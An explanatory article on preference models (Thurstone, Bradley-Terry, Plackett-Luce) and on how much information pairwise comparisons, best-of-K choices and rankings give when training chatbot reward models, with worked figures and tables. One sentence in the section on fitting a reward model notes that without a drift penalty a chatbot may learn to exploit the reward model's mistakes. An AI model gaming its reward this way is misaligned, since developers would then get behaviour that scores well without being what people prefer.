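# How much rankings and multi-item comparisons reveal about preferences

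## How preference answers are modelled

Preference learning infers how much people value different things from the choices they make among them. Psychologists built its basic models in the twentieth century, partly to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as how good someone's handwriting is. AI developers now use the same models to train chatbots on human judgement.

For example, an annotator working for such a developer might read a user's question and a chatbot's four responses, all competent and nearly equal in quality. The developer can show the annotator two of the responses and ask which is better (a pairwise comparison). It can also show all four and ask for only the favourite (a best-of-K choice, with K equal to 4), the best two in order (a top-m ranking, with m equal to 2), or all four in order (a full ranking).

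A pairwise comparison has two possible outcomes, the best-of-four choice has four, the top-two ranking has twelve and the full ranking has 24. The full ranking also orders all six pairs, but it may reveal less than this suggests, because the four responses are nearly equal and much of their order may be chance. Working out how much each kind of answer reveals about the value of the options, meaning the responses or whatever else the annotator compares, requires a model of how the answers come about.

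### Value plus noise

The usual model goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* that an observer who judges the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value. In modern terms, each option has a utility, a number that stands for how much the person values it. When judging, the person perceives each option's utility plus some random noise and picks the option that seems best. Economists call this a random utility model. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution, or bell curve, and in his simplest version, Case V, the noise has the same spread for every option.

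The noise can come from one person's inconsistency or from disagreement between people. Thurstone started with a single observer who judges each pair many times, then extended his law to a group whose members each judge once, which he thought safe as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply the group version to chatbot annotators. In their model, each response has one true utility and each annotator adds a personal bias and then answers without error, so the only randomness is in which annotator gets the question. A 55% win rate then measures how far annotators agree, not how strongly any of them feels, and a response with a trivial advantage that everybody noticed would win every time.

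Most work today uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap, the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred, so its scale is called the log-odds scale. A gap of 0.2 gives A odds of exp(0.2), or 1.22 to 1, which is a probability of 55%. A gap of 1 gives odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73%, and a gap of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1, or 98%. The four chatbot responses might be spaced 0.2 apart, in which case the annotator would prefer the higher of two neighbours only 55% of the time.

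The choice between Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic function makes little practical difference for pairs, because the two give virtually identical predictions, as the psychologist Duncan Luce showed in a 1959 table. Luce's own contribution matters more for larger sets of options.

### From pairs to rankings

Luce's choice axiom describes choice frequencies without reference to noise. It holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If someone picks A over B at odds of 1.22 to 1 when only those two are available, A should still be 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as B when C and D are added. Real choosers sometimes break this rule, notably when some options closely resemble each other. Where it holds, every option has a positive weight, exp(u), and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. With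 two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. Suppose three responses A, B and C have utilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their weights are 1.49, 1.22 and 1.00, which add up to 3.71. The probability that A comes first is 1.49/3.71, or 40.2%. With A gone, B beats C with probability 1.22/2.22, or 55.0%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 0.402 × 0.550, or 22.1%. The same steps give the other five orders:

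| Ranking | First pick | Second pick | Probability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40.2% | 55.0% | 22.1% |
| A, C, B | 40.2% | 45.0% | 18.1% |
| B, A, C | 32.9% | 59.9% | 19.7% |
| B, C, A | 32.9% | 40.1% | 13.2% |
| C, A, B | 26.9% | 55.0% | 14.8% |
| C, B, A | 26.9% | 45.0% | 12.1% |

Random guessing would produce each order 16.7% of the time. The correct order is the most likely, but the annotator still gives a different one almost four times out of five. The three orders that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 55.0%, the same as the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a gap of 0.2, so the two models are always consistent. An annotator who stops after the first m picks has given a top-m ranking, and a best-of-K choice is the case where m is 1. One set of utilities therefore predicts every kind of answer, which makes it possible to compare how much each kind reveals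 about preferences.

The axiom alone does not imply this model, because it covers choices and not rankings. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that the Plackett-Luce probabilities follow when Luce's separate Ranking Postulate is added to the axiom. Suppose a second annotator ranks from the bottom, removing the worst response each time, and follows the same formula with the signs of the utilities reversed. This annotator agrees with the first on every pair, but produces the ranking B, A, C 18.1% of the time instead of 19.7%. The difference is small here, but it means that the model describes people who rank from the top down.

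Thurstone's account of perception and Luce's rule about frequencies coincide if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, also known as the double exponential, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which he credits to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. The proof turns each perceived value into a waiting time, exp(−(utility + noise)), so the highest perceived value becomes the shortest wait. When the noise is Gumbel, these waits behave like the decay times of radioactive atoms, each with a decay rate equal to its option's weight. The chance that a given atom decays first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula.

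The same decay model also covers rankings. Radioactive atoms do not age, so after the first one decays, each of the others is as likely to decay in the next moment as it was at the start. Which one decays second is therefore a fresh choice among those left, and the order of decay is a Plackett-Luce ranking. An annotator who follows this model might pick the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, or might form one noisy impression of each response and sort them. Both procedures give the same probabilities. If the annotator sorts impressions, the six pairwise comparisons in a ranking of four responses all come from four impressions, so they are not independent.

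Yellott also asked whether other noise distributions would work. For pairs, several reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, though he found the alternatives to the Gumbel unappealing. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, only the Gumbel still works once the data include choices among three options. Choices among three therefore provide evidence about the shape of the noise that no number of pairwise comparisons can.

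He also offered a reason to expect Gumbel noise. Suppose a person can choose coffee, tea or milk, and is then offered several identical cups of each, with the same number for every drink. The chance of choosing coffee should not change. Among models of Thurstone's type, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The argument is about what a sensible model should do, so we still need to check how people behave.

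### What the answers can fix

The formulas use only differences between utilities, so the data can reveal only those differences. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so utilities have no natural zero. This limit matters more in chatbot training, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the fit then depends only on differences within each prompt. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a recipe written for another scores 2, the comparisons alone don't show that the poem is better.

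The unit of utility is also arbitrary, so models define it by the noise. Thurstone measured utilities in multiples of the spread of the noise, and the log-odds scale similarly uses the scale parameter of the Gumbel noise. If the gap between two options and the noise both double, the win rate doesn't change. If only the noise doubles, because the annotators are tired or the instructions are vague, an option's win rate can fall from 73% to 62%. The measured gap in utility then falls from 1 to 0.5, although nobody's values have changed. Sun and colleagues therefore fold the noise level into the utilities, and the two cannot be separated using the data.

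All this assumes that the noise is equally large for every option. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* shows that when it isn't, equal win rates can come from unequal gaps between options. He imagined three specimens of handwriting, where judges agree closely about A, less about B and least about C. In his example, 71% of judges would prefer B to A and 71% would prefer C to B. Because the second comparison is noisier, the gap between B and C has to be one and a half times the gap between A and B to produce the same win rate. He thought equal noise was a fair assumption for lifted weights that all look alike, but doubtful for English compositions, which chatbot responses surely resemble more than they do weights.

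Noise also makes it possible to estimate the size of a utility gap. An annotator who never errs prefers A to B every time, whether the gap is 0.2 or 4, so repeating the comparison adds no information. Full rankings do not help, since utilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same error-free order as utilities of 40, 2 and 0. If the annotator's choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins about 55 of 100 comparisons when the gap is 0.2 and about 98 when it is 4. The learner can then estimate the gap from the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which for 55/45 is 0.20. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a version of this for comparisons between trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent passes through. It shows that noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons leave less doubt about the underlying reward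 than perfect comparisons, which reveal only the order.

A single noisy answer still gives only the direction of a preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) distinguishes this ordinal label from the strength of the preference, which is reflected in the choice probabilities. A learner needs many answers to estimate those probabilities.

Some researchers dislike relying on noise in this way. One common model assumes that people prefer whichever trajectory segment collects more reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) presents tasks in which such preferences, when free of error, cannot identify the reward function well enough to recover the best behaviour. Noise of the right form can solve this problem, but the paper calls relying on it "an undesirable crutch", since real human errors may take a different form.

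*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the worry is justified. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in value multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default leaning unrelated to value. A win rate of 55% then fits three explanations equally well: a gap of 0.2 judged with full attention, a gap of 1 judged with a fifth of the attention, or no gap and a slight habit of picking the first response on the screen. If attention and defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, more data of the same sort cannot distinguish these explanations. The Bradley-Terry scale can still be useful, but a gap inferred from win rates is only as reliable as the assumption about noise behind it.

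Researchers can also ask people directly how strong their preference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for this approach and collects statements of how much people would pay for one response over another. It notes that earlier methods that claim to use the intensity of preferences still derive it from a model trained on ordinary comparisons. Numerical ratings are another option, but annotators often do not know how to put a number on quality, which is partly why comparisons remain the standard data.

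### Fitting a reward model

In chatbot training the learner is a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. For each comparison in the data, the network scores the response the annotator chose and the one the annotator rejected. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

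loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's actual answer. If the chosen response scored 0.2 higher, the loss is 0.60, and if it scored 0.2 lower, 0.80. A network that was confidently right, by a margin of 4, incurs a loss of 0.02, and one that was wrong by the same margin incurs 4.02. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, harder the more surprising the answer was. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on score differences, and the same principle extends to losses for whole rankings.

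Developers seldom have a hundred judgments on one pair, so they don't know any particular pair's win rate. Sun and colleagues contrast the model's use in reward modelling with its use in a public chatbot arena, where visitors vote between the outputs of rival systems. The arena had gathered over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 systems, more than 26,000 for each. A typical reward-modelling dataset contains each response once, which makes N/2 comparisons for N responses, far too few to estimate a separate utility for each. The network instead scores responses on features they share. If clear responses beat muddled ones in 73% of otherwise similar pairs, it can learn that clarity adds about 1 to a response's utility, even though no pair appeared twice. Sun and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions the learned scores approach the true ones, up to an added constant, as comparisons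 accumulate.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual objective as the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the chatbot may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Sun and colleagues argue that for such purposes a reward model need only put responses in the right order. That is enough when the developer uses it to pick the best of several finished responses, but under the penalised objective, a reward model with the right order and the wrong gaps between scores will train a different chatbot. The optimum of that objective multiplies the earlier probability of each response by exp(score/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies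 the odds in favour of the better response by about 7, and a gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

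## What one comparison of two similar options reveals

Small differences between scores can change a chatbot considerably, so a developer has reason to ask annotators to compare responses that are close in value. It is less obvious how much their answers reveal. Statisticians often treat a near-tie as the most informative comparison, because the annotator's answer is most sensitive to the gap in value there. Intuitively, a near-tie seems the least informative, because the answer is close to a coin toss.

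Both views are right, but they answer different questions. Comparing two nearly tied options is the best way to measure how large the gap between them is, but the worst way to find out which is better. How much the answer adds also depends on the information the learner already had.

### Measuring the size of the gap

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down an unknown quantity near its true value. To calculate it for one comparison, take the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's answer, and ask how fast this logarithm changes as the assumed gap changes. If it changes quickly, the answer helps to tell one possible gap from another slightly different one. Let p be the probability that the annotator prefers A. The slope of the logarithm is then 1 − p if A wins and −p if B wins. At the true gap these slopes average out to zero,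 and the Fisher information is their variance:

Fisher information = p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is highest for a tie, at 0.25. It is still 0.248 at a gap of 0.2, but only 0.018 at a gap of 4.

The information from independent comparisons adds up. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error (typical size of the error) of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), which is 2/√n for a tie and 7.5/√n for a gap of 4. With 100 comparisons, the learner can measure a gap near zero to within about 0.2, but a gap of 4 only to within about 0.75. It would need 14 times as many comparisons to measure the larger gap equally well.

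One extra win changes the estimated gap more when A already wins almost every time. If A wins 51 of 100 comparisons instead of 50, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.04, but if A wins 99 instead of 98, it rises from 3.9 to 4.6. At a true gap of 4, A wins all 100 about one time in six, which makes the estimate infinite. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, describe the extreme case, where one option is so far above all the others that it almost always comes first and no method can estimate its utility with any accuracy. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about how good either player is.

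Fisher information depends on which unknown is being estimated, and changing the unknown can reverse which comparisons are most informative. The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) point out that a fair coin gives the least Fisher information about the probability of heads. Similarly, 100 comparisons measure a win rate of 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a win rate of 98.2% with a standard error of only 1.3 points. But even a precise win rate can leave the gap between the options uncertain, because gaps of 4 and 5 produce almost the same win rate (98.2% and 99.3%). Increasing the gap from 0 to 1, by contrast, raises the win rate from 50% to 73%.

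Close opponents are also useful for indirect comparisons. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) gives an example with four players whose skills are 201, 200, 199 and 0 on the log-odds scale, where the top two never meet. The third player loses 88% of games against the first and 73% against the second, so those games gradually show that the first player is stronger. The fourth player loses every game against both, so those games don't show which of the two is better.

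### Finding the better option

Suppose now that the learner only wants to know which option is better, and decides by majority vote over repeated comparisons. When the gap is small, the better option's win rate is about ½ + gap/4, so a gap of 0.2 gives it an advantage of only 5 percentage points over a coin toss. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random outcomes strays from its expected value, then gives a sufficient number of comparisons:

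n ≈ (8/gap²) × ln(1/error)

Here "error" is the acceptable probability of choosing the wrong option. Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. For an error of 5%, a gap of 0.2 requires about 600 comparisons. The approximation to the win rate is inaccurate for larger gaps. Using the exact win rate gives about 10 comparisons for a gap of 2.

| Gap | Win rate | Fisher information about the gap | Standard error after 100 comparisons | Comparisons sufficient to find the better option with 5% error |
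|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | neither is better |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.20 | about 600 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 | about 28 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | about 10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 | about 6 |

These numbers are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case. An exact calculation shows that a majority vote reaches 5% error after about 270 comparisons at a gap of 0.2, and after three at a gap of 2. No better analysis of the answers could settle a near-tie with only a handful of comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves a lower limit on the number of comparisons any method needs to tell a gap of a given size from its opposite. At a gap of 0.2 and 5% error, that limit is 81.

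The standard errors explain why the last two columns of the table move in opposite directions. When the gap is 2, ten comparisons measure it to within about 1, which is usually enough to show that it is above zero. When the gap is 0.2, they measure it to within about 0.6, which is more precise but far too coarse to tell 0.2 from −0.2. Near a tie, the precision of each comparison hardly changes as the gap shrinks, but the learner needs more and more precision to tell which option is better.

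Choosing the worse of two similar options also does little harm, because the loss is only the gap between them. Suppose the learner takes whichever option wins a single comparison. With a gap of 0.2, it chooses wrongly 45% of the time, for an average loss of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for a coin toss. With a gap of 2, one comparison cuts the average loss from 1.0 to 0.24. A developer who needs one good response therefore has little reason to pay for 600 judgments on a near-tie, because even a perfect decision would improve on a coin toss by only 0.1.

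Ranking many similar options is somewhat easier than the formula for a single pair suggests. Chen and colleagues study a large group of players with roughly evenly spaced skills, where chance decides which pairs meet. If the players are closer together, neighbours are harder to separate, but each player also has more opponents close enough to provide useful information. Halving the spacing therefore roughly doubles the number of games needed for a given accuracy, instead of quadrupling it. This holds as long as the whole group spans at least about one unit of skill. Once all the players are close to one another, reducing the spacing adds no more useful opponents, and halving it quadruples the number of games needed.

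### What the learner did not already know

Fisher information describes the answer at one particular gap and does not account for what the learner believed before asking. To include those beliefs, we need entropy and mutual information.

Entropy measures uncertainty. Finding out that something with probability q has happened provides log₂(1/q) bits of information, so an outcome with a probability of one half provides 1 bit and one with a probability of one quarter provides 2 bits. In the terms of *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022), each bit halves the range of remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

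entropy = sum of q × log₂(1/q)

When each of the two options has a 50% chance of being chosen, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If one option has a 55% chance, the entropy is 0.993 bits. At 73% it is 0.84 bits, and at 98% it is 0.13 bits. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat equals 1.44 bits.

The learner's predictive entropy is its uncertainty about what the annotator will answer. Some of this uncertainty comes from not knowing the utilities, and the rest is noise that would remain even if the learner knew them exactly. Mutual information is the part that comes from not knowing the utilities:

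mutual information = predictive entropy − average entropy of the answer once the utilities are known

It is also called expected information gain because it equals the average amount by which the answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about the utilities.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The robot could ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the range in half, and the robot cannot predict the answer, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. But the owner can barely tell the two speeds apart, so nearly all of that bit is noise. If the robot asked about 2 and 8 instead, the answer would be just as hard to predict, but an owner with a clear preference for slow or fast movement could answer reliably.

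The same calculation works for two chatbot responses. Suppose the learner's prior treats them as similar, with the same expected utility and an independent uncertainty of standard deviation s around each. The gap between their utilities then has an expected value of zero and a variance of 2s². The learner gives each response a 50% chance of winning, so its predictive entropy is exactly 1 bit. When s is 0.2, a typical gap is about 0.28, which gives the better response a win rate of 57%. Even if the utilities were known, the answer would still have an average entropy of 0.986 bits. The mutual information is the remaining 0.014 bits. At that rate, the learner would need at least 70 answers to gain one bit.

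For small s there is a simple formula, which follows from a result in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*:

mutual information ≈ ½ × Fisher information × variance of the gap = ½ × ¼ × 2s² = s²/4 nats

This formula resolves the contradiction. The Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the answer is to the gap, is at its maximum here, but the variance of the gap is tiny, so there is little left to learn. If the learner knew less beforehand, the same evenly balanced question would provide more information. The answer carries 0.22 bits when s is 1 and 0.60 bits when s is 3, although the predictive entropy is 1 bit in every case. The s²/4 formula overestimates the information at these larger values. No pairwise comparison can carry more than 1 bit, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) gives this limit as one reason why learning from pairs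 can take so much data.

A prediction of 50% can therefore mean that the learner has strong evidence that the options are nearly equal, or that it has almost no information about either. Asking someone to compare the options is almost useless in the first case but may be one of the best questions available in the second. Predictive entropy is the same in both, so a developer who selects questions by that measure alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

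A single answer gives the direction of a preference but almost no information about the size of the gap between the options. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* measures this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known for every trial. One answer carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. If a gap of any given size is as likely to favour the left bar as the right, the answer "left" is equally likely whether the gap is large or small. These judgments were about perception, but the same symmetry argument applies to preferences.

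Inattention reduces all these quantities further. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models attention as a factor that multiplies the gap before the annotator answers. The Fisher information about the true gap is then the square of the attention times p(1 − p), so an annotator who gives a near-tie a fifth of full attention provides one twenty-fifth of the information that full attention would. With no attention and no habitual leaning, the answer is a fair coin toss, which has one bit of entropy but provides no information about the utilities.

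### Equal value and identical content

So far the learner has treated each utility as a separate unknown. A reward model instead calculates utilities from features of the responses, and two responses can have the same utility for very different reasons. In a simple case, the utility depends on two features:

utility = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × detail

The learner has to find the weights w₁ and w₂, which stand for how much people value clarity and detail. If two responses differ by d₁ in clarity and d₂ in detail, the gap in value between them is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂.

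With several unknowns, the Fisher information becomes a matrix. Shen and colleagues give the matrix for one comparison as p(1 − p) times the outer product of the feature difference with itself, which is a table of all the products of its entries. For two features, with a semicolon between the rows, this is

p(1 − p) × [d₁², d₁d₂; d₁d₂, d₂²]

Each diagonal entry is the information the comparison gives about one weight if the other is known. The off-diagonal entries show how much the comparison mixes the two weights. As with a single gap, the matrices of independent comparisons add. Once the comparisons together give information about every direction in which the weights can vary, the inverse of the summed matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights.

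Suppose that people value both features equally, with both weights at 1, but the learner does not know this. It could ask for any of these four comparisons:

| Comparison | Feature difference (clarity, detail) | Win rate | Fisher information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear response and a detailed one | (2, −2) | 50% | [1, −1; −1, 1] |
| Two slightly different versions | (0.1, −0.1) | 50% | [0.0025, −0.0025; −0.0025, 0.0025] |
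| Two identical responses | (0, 0) | 50% | [0, 0; 0, 0] |
| A response better on both features and a worse one | (1, 1) | 88% | [0.105, 0.105; 0.105, 0.105] |

The first three comparisons are all exact ties, so an observer could not tell them apart from the win rates alone. In the first, the annotator must weigh two points of clarity against two points of detail, so the answers reveal a trade-off. If w₁ were 1.5 instead of 1, the gap would be 1 and the clear response would win 73% of the time. After 100 comparisons like the first, the learner can estimate w₁ − w₂ with a standard error of 0.1.

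With two identical responses, the gap is zero whatever the weights are, so no answer can favour one set of weights over another. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question has an expected information gain of zero, the lowest possible, even though its answer is as unpredictable as possible. Comparing the two slightly different versions reveals little more. Their feature difference is a twentieth of the one in the first comparison, and because the information depends on the square of that difference, the learner would need 400 times as many answers to learn the same trade-off equally well. A chatbot that tends to repeat itself could easily produce pairs like these.

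Even the best tie, the comparison between clarity and detail, carries no information about the sum of the weights. Weights of 1 and 1, 3 and 3, or 0 and 0 all predict a win rate of 50%, so the learner can find out that people value the two features equally without finding out whether they care about either. The fourth comparison does provide this information because its answer depends on w₁ + w₂, even though its p(1 − p) is less than half the maximum. With 100 comparisons of each kind, the learner can estimate each weight with a standard error of about 0.16. With either kind alone, it could not estimate the individual weights.

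An uneven comparison can therefore reveal more about a weight than a tie does. Suppose two responses differ only in clarity. A larger difference increases d₁² but moves the win rate away from 50%, which reduces p(1 − p). Their product is highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the clearer response wins 92% of the time. For this reason, Shen and colleagues recommend comparisons with a wide variety of feature differences but moderate differences in reward. When the advantages of two responses cancel out, as clarity and detail do in the first comparison, the features can differ widely without making the answer predictable.

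A real reward model has many more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the language model LLaMA 7B, and a reward model built on it can use all of them to calculate its score. One comparison provides information about only the combination of the 4,096 weights given by its feature difference. Repeating the comparison makes the estimate of that combination more precise but reveals nothing about the others. Comparisons of different responses to different prompts can all contribute to the same combination if their feature differences point in the same direction, so a reward model can learn the value of clarity without seeing any pair twice. Learning that value is also more useful than settling a single near-tie, because it applies to every later response in which clarity varies.

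## How much more a ranking of similar options reveals

One pairwise comparison informs a reward model about a single combination of its weights. A ranking of four responses informs it about up to three, because the differences between the first response and each of the others determine all the remaining differences. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings burden annotators more than pairs do but carry richer information.

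It is easiest to calculate how much more a ranking reveals than a single paired comparison when all the options have exactly the same utility. A ranking also looks least trustworthy in this case, because the order is pure chance. We can measure a ranking's information by its equivalent number of comparisons, which is the number of independent comparisons of pairs, drawn at random from the same set, that would give as much Fisher information as the ranking.

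### Adding up the choices

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so we can work out what one choice is worth and then add up the series. Suppose r options remain and the annotator picks option c. The logarithm of the probability of that choice is

log P(c) = u(c) − log(exp(u(1)) + … + exp(u(r)))

If all the utilities are equal, each option has a probability of 1/r. Raising the utility of the chosen option slightly would increase the logarithm at a rate of 1 − 1/r, and raising the utility of any other option would decrease it at a rate of 1/r. A given option is the chosen one with probability 1/r, so the average squared slope, which is the Fisher information about that option's utility, is

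(1/r)(1 − 1/r)² + (1 − 1/r)(1/r)² = (1/r)(1 − 1/r)

This is the familiar p(1 − p), with p equal to 1/r. Over all r options it adds up to 1 − 1/r. For a pair the total is ½, so a choice among r options is worth

(1 − 1/r) / ½ = 2(1 − 1/r) comparisons.

Comparing totals is enough here because the options are interchangeable, though totals can mislead when two questions inform the learner about different things. With interchangeable options, the average information matrix has one value everywhere on the diagonal and another everywhere off it. Each row must also add up to zero, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change how likely each answer is. Two such matrices can differ only by an overall factor, which their totals determine. The equivalence therefore also holds for anything the learner calculates from the utilities, such as the weights on clarity and detail.

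Choosing the best of K options reveals as much as 2(K − 1)/K pairwise comparisons. That is 1.5 comparisons for four options, and it stays below 2 however long the list is. The choice identifies the favourite but doesn't show how the other options compare with one another.

An annotator who continues down the list fills in those comparisons. With four responses, the first choice is worth 1.5 comparisons, the second (among three) 1.33 and the last (between two) 1, for a total of 3.83. An annotator who stops after the top two has given 2.83. These values add up because each choice is a fresh one among the options that are left. For a full ranking of K options, the sum has K − 1 terms:

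2(1 − 1/K) + … + 2(1 − 1/3) + 2(1 − 1/2) = 2(K − H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

| Number of options (K) | Value of a best-of-K choice | Value of a full ranking | Pairs the ranking implies | Value of a full ranking per option read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 3.83 | 6 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 5.43 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 12.34 | 36 | 1.37 |

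The last column matters if annotators spend most of their time reading the responses. An annotator who reads four responses could compare them as two separate pairs, which is worth 2 comparisons, or rank all four, which is worth 3.83. Picking only the favourite of the four is worth 1.5, less than comparing the two pairs. Picking the favourite of nine is worth 1.78, although it takes as much reading as four and a half pairs.

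Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024) reach the same values by a different route in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, which studies a method that estimates utilities from the long-run behaviour of a random walk between options. When all utilities are equal and each option appears in L rankings of three, the variance of an estimated utility is 18/(7L), provided the method weights the choices efficiently. If each option appeared in L pairwise comparisons instead, the variance would be 4/L. This is 1.56 times as large, which matches the ratio of 0.78 to 0.50 in the table.

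*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) reports simulations with 1,000 options and about 40,000 lists of five. The options' utilities came from a range one unit wide, so they were similar but not equal. The average standard error was 0.234 with only the favourite from each list, 0.166 with the top two and 0.124 with the full ranking. Information is proportional to one over the squared error, so the top two gave 2.0 times as much information as the favourite alone, and the full ranking gave 3.6 times as much. The formula for equal utilities gives 1.9 and 3.4.

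Small differences in utility barely affect the result. By the same calculation, a ranking of four responses spaced 0.2 apart in utility carries 2% less total information than a ranking of four equal ones. A comparison of a random pair carries about 3% less, so the ranking is worth 3.87 such comparisons instead of 3.83.

No such simple formula exists for larger differences, because the value of each later choice depends on which options the annotator has already removed. In *Rank-order choice-based conjoint experiments*, Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2011) derive the general information matrix for consumer surveys, again one ranking step at a time. Evaluating such a matrix means averaging over every possible order. Han and Xu decided against this for a set of Hong Kong horse races, where up to 14 runners could finish in as many as 87 billion orders.

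All these values assume that the annotator makes the last choice in the same way as the first, but people may not. In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues found that survey respondents made their second choices differently from their first.

### Why the implied pairs are not separate evidence

A ranking of nine options orders 36 pairs but gives only about as much information as 12 comparisons, partly because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C, so the third pair adds nothing.

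The pairs also overlap in a less obvious way, because the annotator uses the same noisy impression of an option to compare it with all the others. Suppose A, B and C have equal utilities and we learn only that A ranked ahead of B. The probability that A is also ahead of C in that ranking is two thirds, whereas A would beat C half the time in a separate comparison. The win over B suggests that the annotator's impression of A was a flattering one, so a win over C would be partly due to the same luck.

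Pairs from one ranking are independent under the model only if they have no option in common. A ranking of four options contains at most two such pairs, for example A against B and C against D. Its value of 3.83 is between these two independent pairs and the six pairs it contains in total. The value also exceeds three, although three pairs (first over second, second over third, third over fourth) are enough to write the ranking down. Treated as separate comparisons, those three pairs omit that the favourite beat three rivals at once, which is stronger evidence in its favour than a win over the runner-up alone.

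A learner that counts every pair in a ranking as independent will report standard errors that are too small, by at least a fifth for rankings of four items and at least 40% for rankings of nine. The estimates can still be good.

*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which ranks optimisation algorithms by their results on test problems, gives an example of how large the apparent savings can be. Comparing every pair of twelve algorithms eight times takes 528 comparisons of two runs each, or 1,056 runs. Running all twelve algorithms on the same eight problems takes 96 runs and produces eight rankings, which also give eight results for every pair. The saving appears to be elevenfold, but the paper points out that the pairs in one ranking come from the same runs, so its model describes each ranking as a whole.

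By the formula above, a ranking of twelve algorithms that are about equally good is worth 17.8 separate comparisons, so eight such rankings are worth 142, not 528. Matching the information in 528 separate comparisons would take about 30 rankings, or 360 runs. Ranking still reduces the number of runs, but to about a third rather than an eleventh.

### Information in bits

The equivalent number of comparisons measures how informative a ranking is relative to a single pairwise comparison, but not how much information either provides. Comparing two responses already known to be similar gives a learner very little information, as the calculation with s²/4 nats showed. The same approach works for rankings.

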